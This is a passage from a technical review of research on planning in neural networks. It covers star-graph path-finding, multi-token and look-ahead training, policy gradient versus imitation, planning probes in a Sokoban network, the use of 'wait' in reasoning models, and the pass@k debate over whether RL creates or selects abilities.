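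It also makes 58 harder to learn. Tracing the path backwards takes several lookups in a row. Predicting 9 could have given the model practice at the first lookup, since 9 is the node just before the goal. But once the model can get 9 from 58, it no longer needs that lookup to predict 9. The only training signal left for the lookups is whether the model predicted 58 correctly, and a model that has learned one of them does no better at that than a model that has learned none. If there were ten possible operations at each of five steps, the model would have 100,000 combinations to search.

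*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) argues that once the model has learned the shortcut, learning the first step is at least as hard as learning the parity of a string of bits (whether it has an odd or even number of 1s). Researchers conjecture that the number of examples needed to learn parity directly grows exponentially with the length of the string.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 graphs: a small transformer, the pre-trained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. On graphs with up to ten arms, all three fitted the training data but chose the right arm on new graphs about as often as random guessing would. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models almost always followed that node's arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

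The researchers also trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node, which removes the shortcut, but it still performed at chance. This suggests that the shortcut hurts performance by taking away useful practice rather than by trapping the model in a bad solution. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reproduced the chance-level results on star graphs of several sizes.

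The failure also differs from exposure bias, because the model goes wrong at its first step, before it has made any mistakes to build on. When given the correct first node, the small transformer followed paths of up to 40 nodes with little loss of accuracy.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that a model trained on stories would have similar trouble preparing a plot twist, but they didn't test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text. They also note that a model may learn the first step if the arms are very short or if it has already seen worked examples of path-finding.

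### Teaching the first step without rewards

Bachmann and Nagarajan tried two changes to the training. In one, the model wrote the path in reverse, from the goal to the start, so that every step took a single lookup. In the other, called teacherless training, they replaced the path so far with meaningless tokens, so the model had to predict every node from the prompt alone. The table gives GPT-2 Large's accuracy on paths of five nodes:

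| Arms | Random guess | Ordinary training | First node only | Teacherless | Reversed path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 49% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 19% | 19% | 99% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 98% | 100% |
| 20 | 5% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 100% |

Under teacherless training, the model learned the later nodes before the earlier ones, as it would if it were working backwards from the goal. To write the first node correctly, it had to compute the rest of the path in its hidden states. The model learned this demanding form of hidden planning from correct paths, without any reward.

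But the method was unreliable. The small transformer learned only the simplest graph this way, Mamba learned none, and GPT-2 Large failed when the two arms had twenty nodes each. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes this inconsistency. Still, even occasional success is evidence that teacher forcing contributes to the problem.

Multi-token prediction is less drastic. The model still sees the correct path so far, but extra outputs train it to predict several upcoming tokens at once. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that training the model to predict just one additional token raised accuracy on a two-armed graph from 50 to 100 percent, given 500,000 training examples. After training, the model used only its ordinary next-token output.

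Huang and colleagues then used a graph that branches at every step, so the model could never just follow the only available connection. On this graph, ordinary training began to work as the models and datasets grew, which supports the claim that the shortcut was a large part of the problem. Multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, especially with little data or a small model.

To explain the remaining advantage, Huang and colleagues analysed a two-layer model on a graph with two arms of three nodes. The first layer learned to attend to the goal, and the second found the node that leads to it. The extra output trains the first layer more directly, whereas ordinary training mixes the signals to the two layers. The proof covers a path so short that Bachmann and Nagarajan expected ordinary training to be able to handle it, but Huang and colleagues saw similar attention patterns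 in an eight-layer transformer on graphs with five arms of five nodes.

The benefit varied greatly between tasks. In 3-SAT, the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Accuracy rose from 10 percent with ordinary training to 87 percent when the model learned to predict seven tokens at once. In Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60 to 65 percent.

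*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, March 2026) describes latent look-ahead training, which adds computation as well as a new training signal. The model feeds its hidden state back into itself several times before it writes a token. Training pushes each of these extra states to predict a token further ahead. The extra states can also attend to one another, so a guess about a later token can change the model's choice of the next one.

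In a Sudoku, a cell might seem to allow either 1 or 3, but it must be 1 if another cell in the row can only be 3. A two-layer model solved 78 percent of 4×4 Sudokus with ordinary training and 93.5 percent with latent look-ahead. On standard 9×9 puzzles, accuracy rose from 12.5 to 35.5 percent.

More computation alone doesn't explain these gains. When Noci and colleagues gave the model the same number of blank tokens to compute with, it solved 86 percent of the small puzzles and no more of the large ones than before. An ordinary model with 32 layers solved 80 percent of the small puzzles. On mazes, though, look-ahead improved accuracy only from 18.5 to 21.5 percent, or six more mazes out of 200. When the researchers added the method to two pre-trained language models, the results on mathematics and logic were mixed and roughly matched ordinary fine-tuning. The pre-trained models seemed to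 have trouble learning to look ahead in this way.

A reward for reaching the goal might not teach a model to solve the star graph. A model that guesses between two arms would earn the reward half the time, so it would have plenty of successes to learn from. But the reward would only show which first node was correct, and GPT-2 Large failed to learn from that information when it was trained on the first node alone. If the model could write other text before its answer, such as the path traced backwards from the goal, RL could also reinforce that text.

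### What exploration adds to imitation

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* compares RL with imitation on a different path-finding task. Every problem uses the same 100-node graph, and the prompt gives only a start and a target, so the model has to learn the graph's connections from example paths and store them in its parameters. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on about 20 percent of the possible start–target pairs, with ten randomly generated paths for each, and tested it on the rest.

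Under a simplifying assumption, imitation provably teaches the model how often nodes occur together. Suppose that, on paths to node 40, the examples go from node 12 to node 31 eight times and from node 12 to node 9 twice. The best imitator copies these proportions, so it chooses node 31 with 80 percent probability even if both routes work equally well. If no example path to node 40 passes through node 5, training does not determine what the model should do there. Even if other examples show that 5 leads to 12 and that 12 leads to 40, the model doesn't combine them. In an experiment on a graph of moves for stacking blocks, a model trained by imitation also gave little weight to some valid moves that were rare in the examples.

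The researchers then continued training copies of the same checkpoint. Some copies kept imitating the original examples, and their accuracy on new pairs fell steadily. The researchers trained the others with policy gradient, the basic form of the RL algorithms commonly used to train language models. These copies generated their own paths for the training pairs and received a reward of 1 for each valid path. Their accuracy on new pairs improved.

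This is close to an ideal comparison for isolating the effect of RL. With a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty, the policy-gradient loss is the same as the imitation loss on the correct paths the model has just written. RL's advantage comes from exploration, because the model sometimes tries a connection that was rare or absent in the examples for that target and learns from it if it works. As in the algebra example, repeatedly training the model to imitate its own correct responses should therefore work just as well.

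The simplifying assumption is that the model's choice of the next node depends only on the current node and the target, and the attention patterns in the trained transformers support it. Such a model works like a lookup table that gives the next node for each pair of current node and target. RL corrects the entries in the table. This matters for what counts as planning, because the model can use those entries without representing any later part of the route.

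### Why policy gradient settles on one route

Without a KL penalty, the policy-gradient models reached 100 percent accuracy on the training pairs but eventually wrote only one path for each. Suppose two paths are equally good and the model chooses each half the time. Whenever it samples one, the reward makes that path slightly more likely. These changes cancel on average, but nothing restores an even split, so random differences accumulate until one path dominates. In the experiments, accuracy on new pairs began to fall as the models narrowed to one path per pair.

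Part of this result depends on the algorithm. The researchers give every correct path the same reward, even when all the model's paths are correct. An algorithm that subtracts the average reward would stop changing the model once all its paths were correct, because every reward would equal the average. The model could still lose variety before then.

A KL penalty preserves more routes by keeping the model close to the imitator it started from. But if the imitator gave a good connection a low probability, the penalty also prevents RL from raising that probability very far. Models with a stronger penalty kept more variety but were less accurate on the training pairs.

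Q-learning, an RL method better known from game playing, can avoid this trade-off. It estimates how much reward will follow from each possible next step. But it failed almost completely when only a complete valid path was rewarded. The model's estimates depend only on the current node and the target, and the best continuation from node 12 is the same however the path reached it, so a forbidden jump to node 12 gets the same estimate as a legitimate move there. The estimates for all nodes other than the target become equal and no longer help the model choose the next step.

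The researchers fixed this by scoring individual steps. The model gained 1 for reaching the target and lost 1 for every move between unconnected nodes. At the theoretical optimum, a next node scores 1 if it is connected to the current one and can lead to the target, 0 if it meets only one of these conditions, and −1 if it meets neither. All good routes score equally, so training doesn't push the model to abandon any of them. The model was also clearly more accurate on new pairs than the policy-gradient models. But the extra penalties gave it direct information about which connections existed, so the result doesn't show what it could learn from a reward for the final outcome alone.

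### Information about routes not taken

A model that compares routes before choosing one should have some information about the routes it rejects. *Internal Planning in Language Models* looked for this in small transformers trained without RL. Each prompt described a graph with two correct paths and one decoy, which shared no intermediate nodes. The researchers compressed the model's hidden states into short codes and measured how much information these codes shared with each path. They included only cases where the model wrote a correct path.

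On paths of four nodes, the hidden states contained 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy in the model trained on next-token prediction, and 6.3 times as much in the one trained on multi-token prediction. On paths of six nodes, the ratios were only 1.5 for the next-token model and 1.8 for the multi-token model. The multi-token model was also more accurate on the longer paths (85 percent versus 60 percent).

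For short paths, the hidden states contained more information about the second intermediate node than the first, which is consistent with the model working backwards from the goal. But a model that traced every connection back from the goal would also collect information about both correct paths without comparing them. The researchers did not change the hidden states to test whether the model used this information, and they say they did not measure planning directly. The experiment does show that information about alternatives can appear without RL.

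### How reward makes rare working common

Writing out intermediate steps can make a problem much easier. Parity is an extreme example. Learning to give the parity of 50 bits in one step is very hard, but keeping a running result is easy, because each step depends only on the previous result and the next bit. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the running parity is odd, odd, even, odd.

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on a mixture of long examples, which included the running parity, and short ones, which gave only the answer. They then switched to RL with a reward for the correct answer. In the main experiment, a quarter of the examples were long. Before RL, when the model always wrote its most likely token, its accuracy stayed around 50 percent even after more than ten million examples. Once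 RL began, accuracy quickly rose to 100 percent and the typical response grew from one token to 50.

The model had already learned the long method before RL. When the researchers sampled from it normally, it wrote a long, correct response about 25 percent of the time and a short guess otherwise. Half the guesses were right, so its overall accuracy was 62.5 percent. The long method didn't appear when the model always chose the most likely token. Its most likely first token was the first bit, which is also the first running result. Stopping there had a probability of 60 percent, so the model stopped and left the first bit as its answer.

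RL changes this balance because long responses are always correct and short ones only half the time. If training keeps only the correct responses, the ratio of long to short doubles in each round. Starting with 5 percent long responses, the idealised calculation gives:

| Round of RL | Long responses | Accuracy when sampling | Accuracy with the likeliest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 52% | 50% |
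| 1 | 10% | 55% | 50% |
| 2 | 17% | 59% | 50% |
| 3 | 30% | 65% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 73% | 100% |

The jump comes when long responses exceed one third of the total, because the model is then more likely to continue after the first token than to stop. The probability of using a method the model already had was rising from the first round, although the last column alone might suggest that the model suddenly acquired a new ability in round four.

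Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of this result for a simplified model. They show that the long examples can be quite rare, provided they are not exponentially rare in the number of bits. The model must also have learned from them before RL begins. When RL began too early in the parity experiment, responses sometimes became longer without becoming correct. When models had to multiply two seven-digit numbers and only 10 percent of the examples showed the working, pre-training never taught them the long method, so RL could not succeed.

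Tsilivis and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, a pre-trained language model, on school mathematics problems. Only 5 percent of the fine-tuning examples included reasoning. With RL, the model soon matched and then exceeded the accuracy of one fine-tuned only on examples with reasoning. By the end, its responses no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. The researchers think it was then using what it had learned in pre-training, so the parity mechanism may explain only the initial improvement.

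The model can learn to start writing the running parity because responses that do this usually earn a reward. It doesn't have to foresee the answer, just as with opening B in the algebra example.

RL can also teach a model to write out a procedure without showing it examples. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the prompt lists the connections of two separate chains and names a node in one of them. The model must name the last node of that chain. It may write other nodes first, but only its final answer affects the reward. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve every version of this task in a single step.

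Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that RL leads a simplified one-layer transformer to write out the chain node by node. The model could also earn the reward by moving back and forth along the correct chain until it happened to reach the end, but training favours the direct route.

Success depends on training with enough easy problems, in which the starting node is close to the end of the chain. A barely competent model sometimes solves these by luck, and the reward strengthens the steps it took. It can then use the same steps on longer chains, including lengths it never saw in training. Without easy problems, the model is so unlikely to reach the right end by correct steps that it learns almost nothing, even after exponentially long training. The trained model again writes out the whole procedure, and each step requires only the previous node and the list of connections.

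### Internal plans in a Sokoban network

The clearest evidence that reward can produce hidden planning comes from a network trained to play Sokoban, not from a language model. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze but can't pull them, so one careless push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game through RL over 250 million moves, without being given a planning algorithm or a separate model of how the game works.

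They require a planner to form possible sequences of future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it does. This is more demanding than the tests used on couplets, which did not require the model to evaluate anything.

The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". The probes read the part of the network's memory that corresponded to the square, and they did far better than similar probes that read the board itself. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

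These routes developed as the network computed, often growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some examples, the network first planned a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. In others, it changed which box should go to which target. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the network evaluates its plans. But the evidence consists of selected examples, and a plan could also improve because its two ends failed to meet, without the network separately judging that the plan was bad.

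In a more systematic test, the researchers gave the network extra time by making it stand still for the first five moves of a puzzle. Over those moves, the probes' predictions of its later behavior became steadily more accurate. The researchers also examined versions of the network saved during the first 50 million moves of training. The better the probes worked on a version, the more additional puzzles it tended to solve when given extra time. The plans and the ability to benefit from extra time therefore emerged together, although this correlation alone doesn't show that one caused the other.

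To test causation, Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and added a direction that pointed down the long route at its beginning. The table shows how often the network then solved the puzzle by the long route, compared with a control that used directions from untrained probes:

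| Layer changed | Player's route | Control | Box's route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The researchers repeated the "never" signal at every move, so some of the effect may have come from blocking the short route. But they changed only a few squares, and in the examples they show, the network formed a new plan for the rest of the long route. Suppressing "rabbit" in the Claude couplet had a similar effect.

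A later experiment adds some support. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) describes giving a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asking whether it planned, without showing them the earlier results. On average, the agents recovered 76 percent of the original findings. They were better at finding the representations of future moves than at showing what effects those representations had, and they did not discover that the network planned from both ends. Chung worked on both studies, so the replication is not fully independent.

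Bush and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Jenner and others that found evidence of look-ahead in a chess-playing network but did not test for the wider ability to form and evaluate plans.

The Sokoban network had no pre-training, so its planning must have come from RL. This shows that reward can produce hidden planning, but not that reward is necessary for it. The researchers did not train the same network to imitate good solutions, which might also have taught it to plan.

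### What a language model lacks within one token

The Sokoban network's design suits it to planning. Its memory has a place for each square of the board, so it can lay out a route in memory as it would run on the board. Before each move, the network runs the same three layers three times, then carries the result over to the next move. This lets it keep revising one plan, and standing still gives it more time to do so.

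A standard language model passes through its layers only once for each token, so it can refine a plan from one layer to the next but can't return to the first layer and continue until the plan is good enough. Stories and proofs also lack the fixed layout of a Sokoban board, which makes it harder for researchers to know what a plan would look like in the hidden states.

Planning may not require repeated computation. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a version of their network that ran its layers only once per move, and in a ResNet, another type of network. A language model with dozens of layers might therefore do a limited amount of similar planning within one token. For a longer search, it would need either a modification such as latent look-ahead or a way to write intermediate results and read them back.

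## Written plans in reasoning models: whether reinforcement learning creates or selects them

Models trained with RL on checkable answers often write out intermediate results at length, and some of this text looks like planning. For example, a model may describe an approach, try it, and then abandon it for another. RL might create this behavior, or it might only make it more frequent in models already capable of it.

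### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developer's own account, the company applied RL to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning. The model wrote 16 responses to each question. A program rewarded each response for a correct answer and, with equal weight, for putting the reasoning between two markers before the answer. It did not directly reward the content of the reasoning.

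Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its responses became much longer, and it more often checked its work and tried alternatives. At one point in training, its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. In a much-quoted response, after squaring both sides of an equation, it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again. *DeepSeek-R1* presents such behavior as a strategy the model developed by itself. In the published excerpt, however, the model then squares both sides again, so the excerpt doesn't show it trying a new approach.

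Some of the change came from the setup. The prompt told the model to reason before answering, so the model did not have to discover that format through RL. The developers also doubled the maximum response length after step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped then. On the other hand, the KL penalty restrained the model less than it does in the usual theory. Every 400 steps, the developers replaced the reference model with the current one, so training could move the model far from the base model in stages.

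The base model already wrote some passages of this kind. *DeepSeek-R1* does not compare these passages with R1-Zero's, but *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base produced a fair number of self-reflections on 500 mathematics problems, including the words "aha" and "wait". R1-Zero wrote self-reflections more often, but responses that contained them were not necessarily more accurate. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes two attempts to replicate the training. In one, self-reflection was present before RL began. In the other, the model learned to correct itself in complex ways without ever using the "aha" wording.

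### Where "wait" comes from

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. They counted a model as using the word if it appeared at least 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens:

| Training | Models that used "wait" | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RL on a base model that lacked the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Imitation of written reasoning, from a base model that lacked it | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
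| RL on a model that already used it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

The 18 models in the first row still improved by a median of 42.9 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. One of them, Open-Reasoner-Zero, went from 10.8 to 91.4 percent but wrote "wait" only four times in 2.4 million tokens. Similar phrases, such as "hold on" and "let me check", did not replace it.

In Olmo 3, the word was almost absent after the main phase of pre-training. Its frequency rose to about 4 uses per 1,000 tokens during midtraining, when the developers added thinking traces. RL applied directly to the finished base model raised it from about 5 to nearly 13. R1-Zero fits this pattern, since its base model also used the word before RL.

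RL can change how a model uses a word it already used before RL, as well as how often. Kou and colleagues gave Olmo 3 partial solutions, some correct and some with one arithmetic error inserted, and checked whether a word such as "wait" or "actually" appeared within the next two sentences. After RL, the model's use of these words better distinguished errors from correct steps, though it also wrote them more readily overall. RL had therefore made the model better at reacting to mistakes, rather than only selecting an existing habit of speech. But this result comes from one RL recipe, and another that the researchers applied to the same base model did not make these words more common.

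### How to count planning phrases

A plan is more likely to take a phrase or a sentence than a single word like "wait". In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (ICLR 2026), Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the planning in a response from the routine work. They count phrases such as "let's try a different approach" and "we can use the fact that" as planning, and everything else, including calculations and substitutions, as execution.

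They compiled a list of planning phrases automatically:

1. They took sequences of three to five words from a large collection of successful solutions.
2. They grouped sequences with similar meanings, using a program that converts text into lists of numbers.
3. For each group, they counted how many solutions contained at least one of its members, and kept the most common 20 percent of groups.

Any token in a listed phrase counts as a planning token. The rationale is that a planning phrase such as "Let's consider the case" can appear in solutions to many different problems, whereas a particular calculation usually can't.

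The published list is much broader than the idea of a planning phrase. It includes "let's backtrack" and "the plan is to", as well as "but", "so", "now", "therefore" and "we can". Steps that start from sequences of at least three words should not produce single words. Wang and colleagues give "so we add 5 to both sides" as an example of routine execution, but "so" is on their list of planning phrases. They also expect a planning phrase to appear rarely within any one solution, but none of the three steps checks this.

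Wang and colleagues tested the list by removing 30 percent of the phrases at random, and their main results barely changed. This suggests that the results do not depend on the list being complete. The test does not show whether the listed phrases express plans, because a random 70 percent of the list has about the same mixture of plans and connecting words as the whole.

### Two phases of training

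The researchers used this list to follow eight models through RL and described two overlapping phases. In the first, the models became more reliable at execution. In the second, they used a wider range of planning phrases, and their responses became longer and more accurate.

The evidence comes from two kinds of entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Token entropy is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token. It is 1 bit if two tokens each have a probability of one half, and 0 if one token is certain. During the first phase, the token entropy of execution tokens fell, as did their perplexity, which measures how improbable the tokens are under the model on average.

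Semantic entropy, as the paper defines it, is calculated from how often the model uses each planning phrase across its responses. A model that used two phrases equally often would score 1 bit, and one that used eight equally often would score 3 bits. In the Qwen models, semantic entropy rose steadily while the variety of the routine steps that followed a given planning phrase stayed about the same. A model can therefore become more predictable from one token to the next while its choice of planning phrases becomes more varied. This complicates the finding that RL narrows what models write, because routine text dominates most measures of variety.

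Some strong models skipped most of the first phase. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B went through the first phase but never reached the second, and its accuracy stalled and then declined. A version of Llama that had first imitated DeepSeek R1's reasoning began to vary its planning phrases immediately. In Llama models, this variety seems to depend on what the model imitated before RL.

The timing also doesn't show that new plans caused the higher scores. A longer response has more room for checks, alternatives and second attempts, each with its own stock phrases, so length alone could raise semantic entropy. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the errors in failed responses, and found that planning and strategy errors declined more than others. That supports their account more directly, but it relies on a language model's judgment of where a solution went wrong. Kou and colleagues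 compared automated and human judgments on a related question, whether models were revising their work, and found that the automated judgments sometimes showed the opposite trend from the human ones.

### Extra credit for planning phrases

If planning is what limits a model's progress, RL should work better when it concentrates on planning. Wang and colleagues tested this with HICRA, a method that raises the credit of planning tokens by a fifth of its absolute value, rather than giving every token in a response the same credit.

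In the algebra example, planning tokens would receive +0.89 instead of +0.74 in correct responses, and −0.21 instead of −0.26 in wrong ones. On several models, this worked better than standard GRPO, the algorithm used for R1-Zero:

| Model and test | Before RL | GRPO | HICRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Base, AIME 2024 | 9.4% | 24.9% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3 4B Base, MATH-500 | 63.8% | 83.0% | 89.0% |
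| Qwen2.5 7B Base, AIME 2024 | 3.5% | 16.3% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, AIME 2024 | 4.2% | 8.9% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MATH-500 | 50.2% | 53.0% | 54.8% |

HICRA's gains were weak and inconsistent for Llama. On four of six tests with Qwen2.5 7B, it scored the same as Open-Reasoner-Zero, which gives planning phrases no special treatment.

HICRA also encourages planning phrases that make no difference. If a phrase appears equally often in correct and wrong responses, its credits cancel out under ordinary RL, but under HICRA they would average about +0.08 in the algebra example. The method therefore pushes the model towards all the listed phrases, and part of the benefit may come from writing more connecting words, which lead to longer responses and more varied attempts. A useful control would give the same extra credit to equally common phrases unrelated to strategy, but the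 paper's three main baselines do not include one.

### Whether a strategic phrase is a plan

Counting phrases like "let's try a different approach" can't show whether a model is planning, because the model could have learned that the phrase often appears in successful solutions and write it without changing its method. The phrase is a plan only if the model then tries a different approach. The test for hidden planning was whether changing an early representation changed the later text. The equivalent test for a written plan is to edit it, for example by replacing "let's use induction" with "let's look for a factor", and see which method the model then uses.

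In a related experiment, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning*) made a base model use words that an RL-trained model used often. They trained Qwen3 4B Base with RL and tested both versions on 120 AIME problems. The RL-trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response and the base model 0.3 times. Inserting "Wait" into the base model's responses didn't help, which suggests that the word itself doesn't prompt useful checking. When the researchers inserted it wherever the base model wrote a new heading straight after a formula, accuracy fell from 10.0 to 4.5 percent. In another version, they inserted it whenever it was among the base model's five likeliest next tokens. All 282 responses with at least six insertions were wrong, although six is close to the RL-trained model's average.

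A word that is useful after a mistake can interrupt a solution that was going well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that RL may make a model better at detecting when its reasoning has gone wrong. Their fixed rules for placing these words were crude, so a better rule might still help. The experiment does show that the frequency of such words is a poor measure of planning. It is a separate question whether the written steps determine the final answer at all.

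### Predicting what a command will do

Some written reasoning comes closer to planning in the stricter sense that Bush and colleagues applied to the Sokoban network. In that sense, a system plans only if it predicts the consequences of possible actions. For instance, an AI agent may write down what it expects a command to return before running it. The actual output then shows whether the prediction was right.

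In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) measured this before and after RL, starting with a Qwen3.5 model that had already had supervised fine-tuning. During RL, the model received a history of commands and results, followed by the next command, and had to write what the computer would return. The reward depended on how closely this matched the real response. The model took no actions of its own during this training.

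The researchers then tested the model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which an agent works by typing commands. They looked for turns where the model's reasoning contained an explicit prediction and compared each prediction with what happened. The predictions were correct 69.9 percent of the time before RL and 78.3 percent after. The share of tasks completed rose from 33.3 to 39.6 percent, and scores also improved on six other sets of agent tasks.

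One task required the model to set up a mailing list on a mail server that kept rejecting the list's address. Before RL, the model predicted that changing the delivery route would be enough, and it tried variations on this until time ran out. After RL, it predicted that the server would reject the address before checking the route, so it changed the table of permitted addresses instead and completed the task. The reasoning after RL contains a possible action, a predicted consequence and a different action chosen in response.

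This is good evidence that RL can improve the predictions in a written plan, but the experiment rewarded prediction directly, so it provides little evidence about whether a reward for correct answers, like R1-Zero's, would have the same effect. The two accuracy figures may also come from different kinds of turns, because the experiment did not fix when each model wrote a prediction. The model's predictions were already right 69.9 percent of the time before this RL, so the RL did not create the habit of predicting. The experiment also had no comparison with a model trained to imitate the same computer responses, which might have improved as much.

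### What pass@k measures

The wider dispute is about whether RL gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Much of the dispute involves a measure called pass@k. Researchers draw k responses to each problem and count the problem as solved if at least one is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k with a large k is supposed to show whether a model can solve a problem at all.

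Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves the first in 10 percent of attempts and the second in 2 percent. After RL, the model solves the first in 90 percent of attempts and never solves the second. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance of success in one attempt. Averaged over the two problems, this gives:

| Attempts (k) | Base model | After RL |
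|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The RL-trained model is far better if you want a single answer, but the base model solves more problems if you can check a hundred answers and keep the right one. If this pattern is typical, RL selects among the base model's solutions and loses some of them.

### Base models given many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in nearly every comparison. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions trained with RL but no supervised fine-tuning. The RL-trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more problems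 at k = 128. Tests on programming and on problems with images gave similar results, though the starting models in those tests were already instruction-tuned.

Given many attempts, a base model could reach correct answers by guessing. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. On GSM8K's school mathematics questions, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME problems, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Programs are harder to get right by guessing, because they must pass a series of tests.

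They also asked whether the base model could have written the RL-trained model's solutions. The base model gave these solutions low perplexity, similar to that of its own most typical responses. This suggests that RL moved the model towards text the base model already favoured. However, the comparison covered only two AIME problems.

Further RL widened the gap between the two measures. In one run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell. Making the RL-trained model's sampling as random as the base model's recovered only a little of that loss. Six RL algorithms gave similar results, but a model trained to imitate DeepSeek R1's written reasoning scored above its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitating a stronger model can introduce new ways of reasoning, whereas current RL is limited by what the base model can do.

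### Three replies

One objection is that pass@k measures ability poorly. With too few attempts, a solution that RL has only made rare can look as if it has disappeared. If the RL-trained model in the example still solved the second problem once in 1,000 attempts, its average would be 55 percent at k = 100 and 82 percent at k = 1,000. With enough attempts, a base model would solve everything, because it gives almost any text some tiny probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that their base models succeed within a practical number of attempts.

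Guessing also matters more on some tests than others. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 256 times would have about a 23 percent chance of hitting the right answer at least once. A model that gives more varied answers has more chances to guess correctly. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the base model gave an average of 9.4 different answers in 16 responses to a problem, and the RL-trained model gave 8.0. Yue and colleagues' hand checks make it unlikely that luck explains the whole pattern, but they covered few problems.

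A second reply is that the RL runs were too short or used the wrong problems. Liu, Diao and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged RL expands what models can solve. R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, compared with 832 for one programming model that Yue and colleagues tested, although steps in different runs are not the same size. But more steps on the same problems are unlikely to be enough, since pass@256 fell as training went on. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that if none of a model's responses to a problem is correct, a reward for correct answers gives it nothing to learn from. These are the problems that most need a new approach. Ran-Milo and colleagues similarly found that RL on long chains succeeds only if training includes enough easy chains.

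The third and strongest reply is that new abilities can be new combinations of old skills. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL improves a model on sub-tasks it can already solve, and that the model can then complete long chains of reasoning that the base model could not. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also argues that models learn new skills in RL by combining old ones.

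Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If RL on shorter problems raises the model's reliability to 90 percent per step, it solves the long problem 12 percent of the time. With 256 attempts each, the base model would have a 0.02 percent chance of success and the RL-trained model would almost certainly succeed. RL has only made each step more reliable, but the model can now solve a problem that the base model almost never would.

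On this argument, creation and selection differ in degree, and the result of an experiment depends on the problems it uses. Yue and colleagues mostly used problems that base models can solve within a few hundred attempts, which leaves little room for RL to improve results when models are allowed many attempts. RL would be more likely to show an advantage on problems that require longer combinations of familiar steps.

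### Similar gains from sampling alone

If RL mostly selects written plans rather than creating them, it should be possible to select them without RL. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to draw better responses from a model without training it further. Their method, power sampling, raises the model's probability for each whole response to the fourth power and rescales the results. A response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

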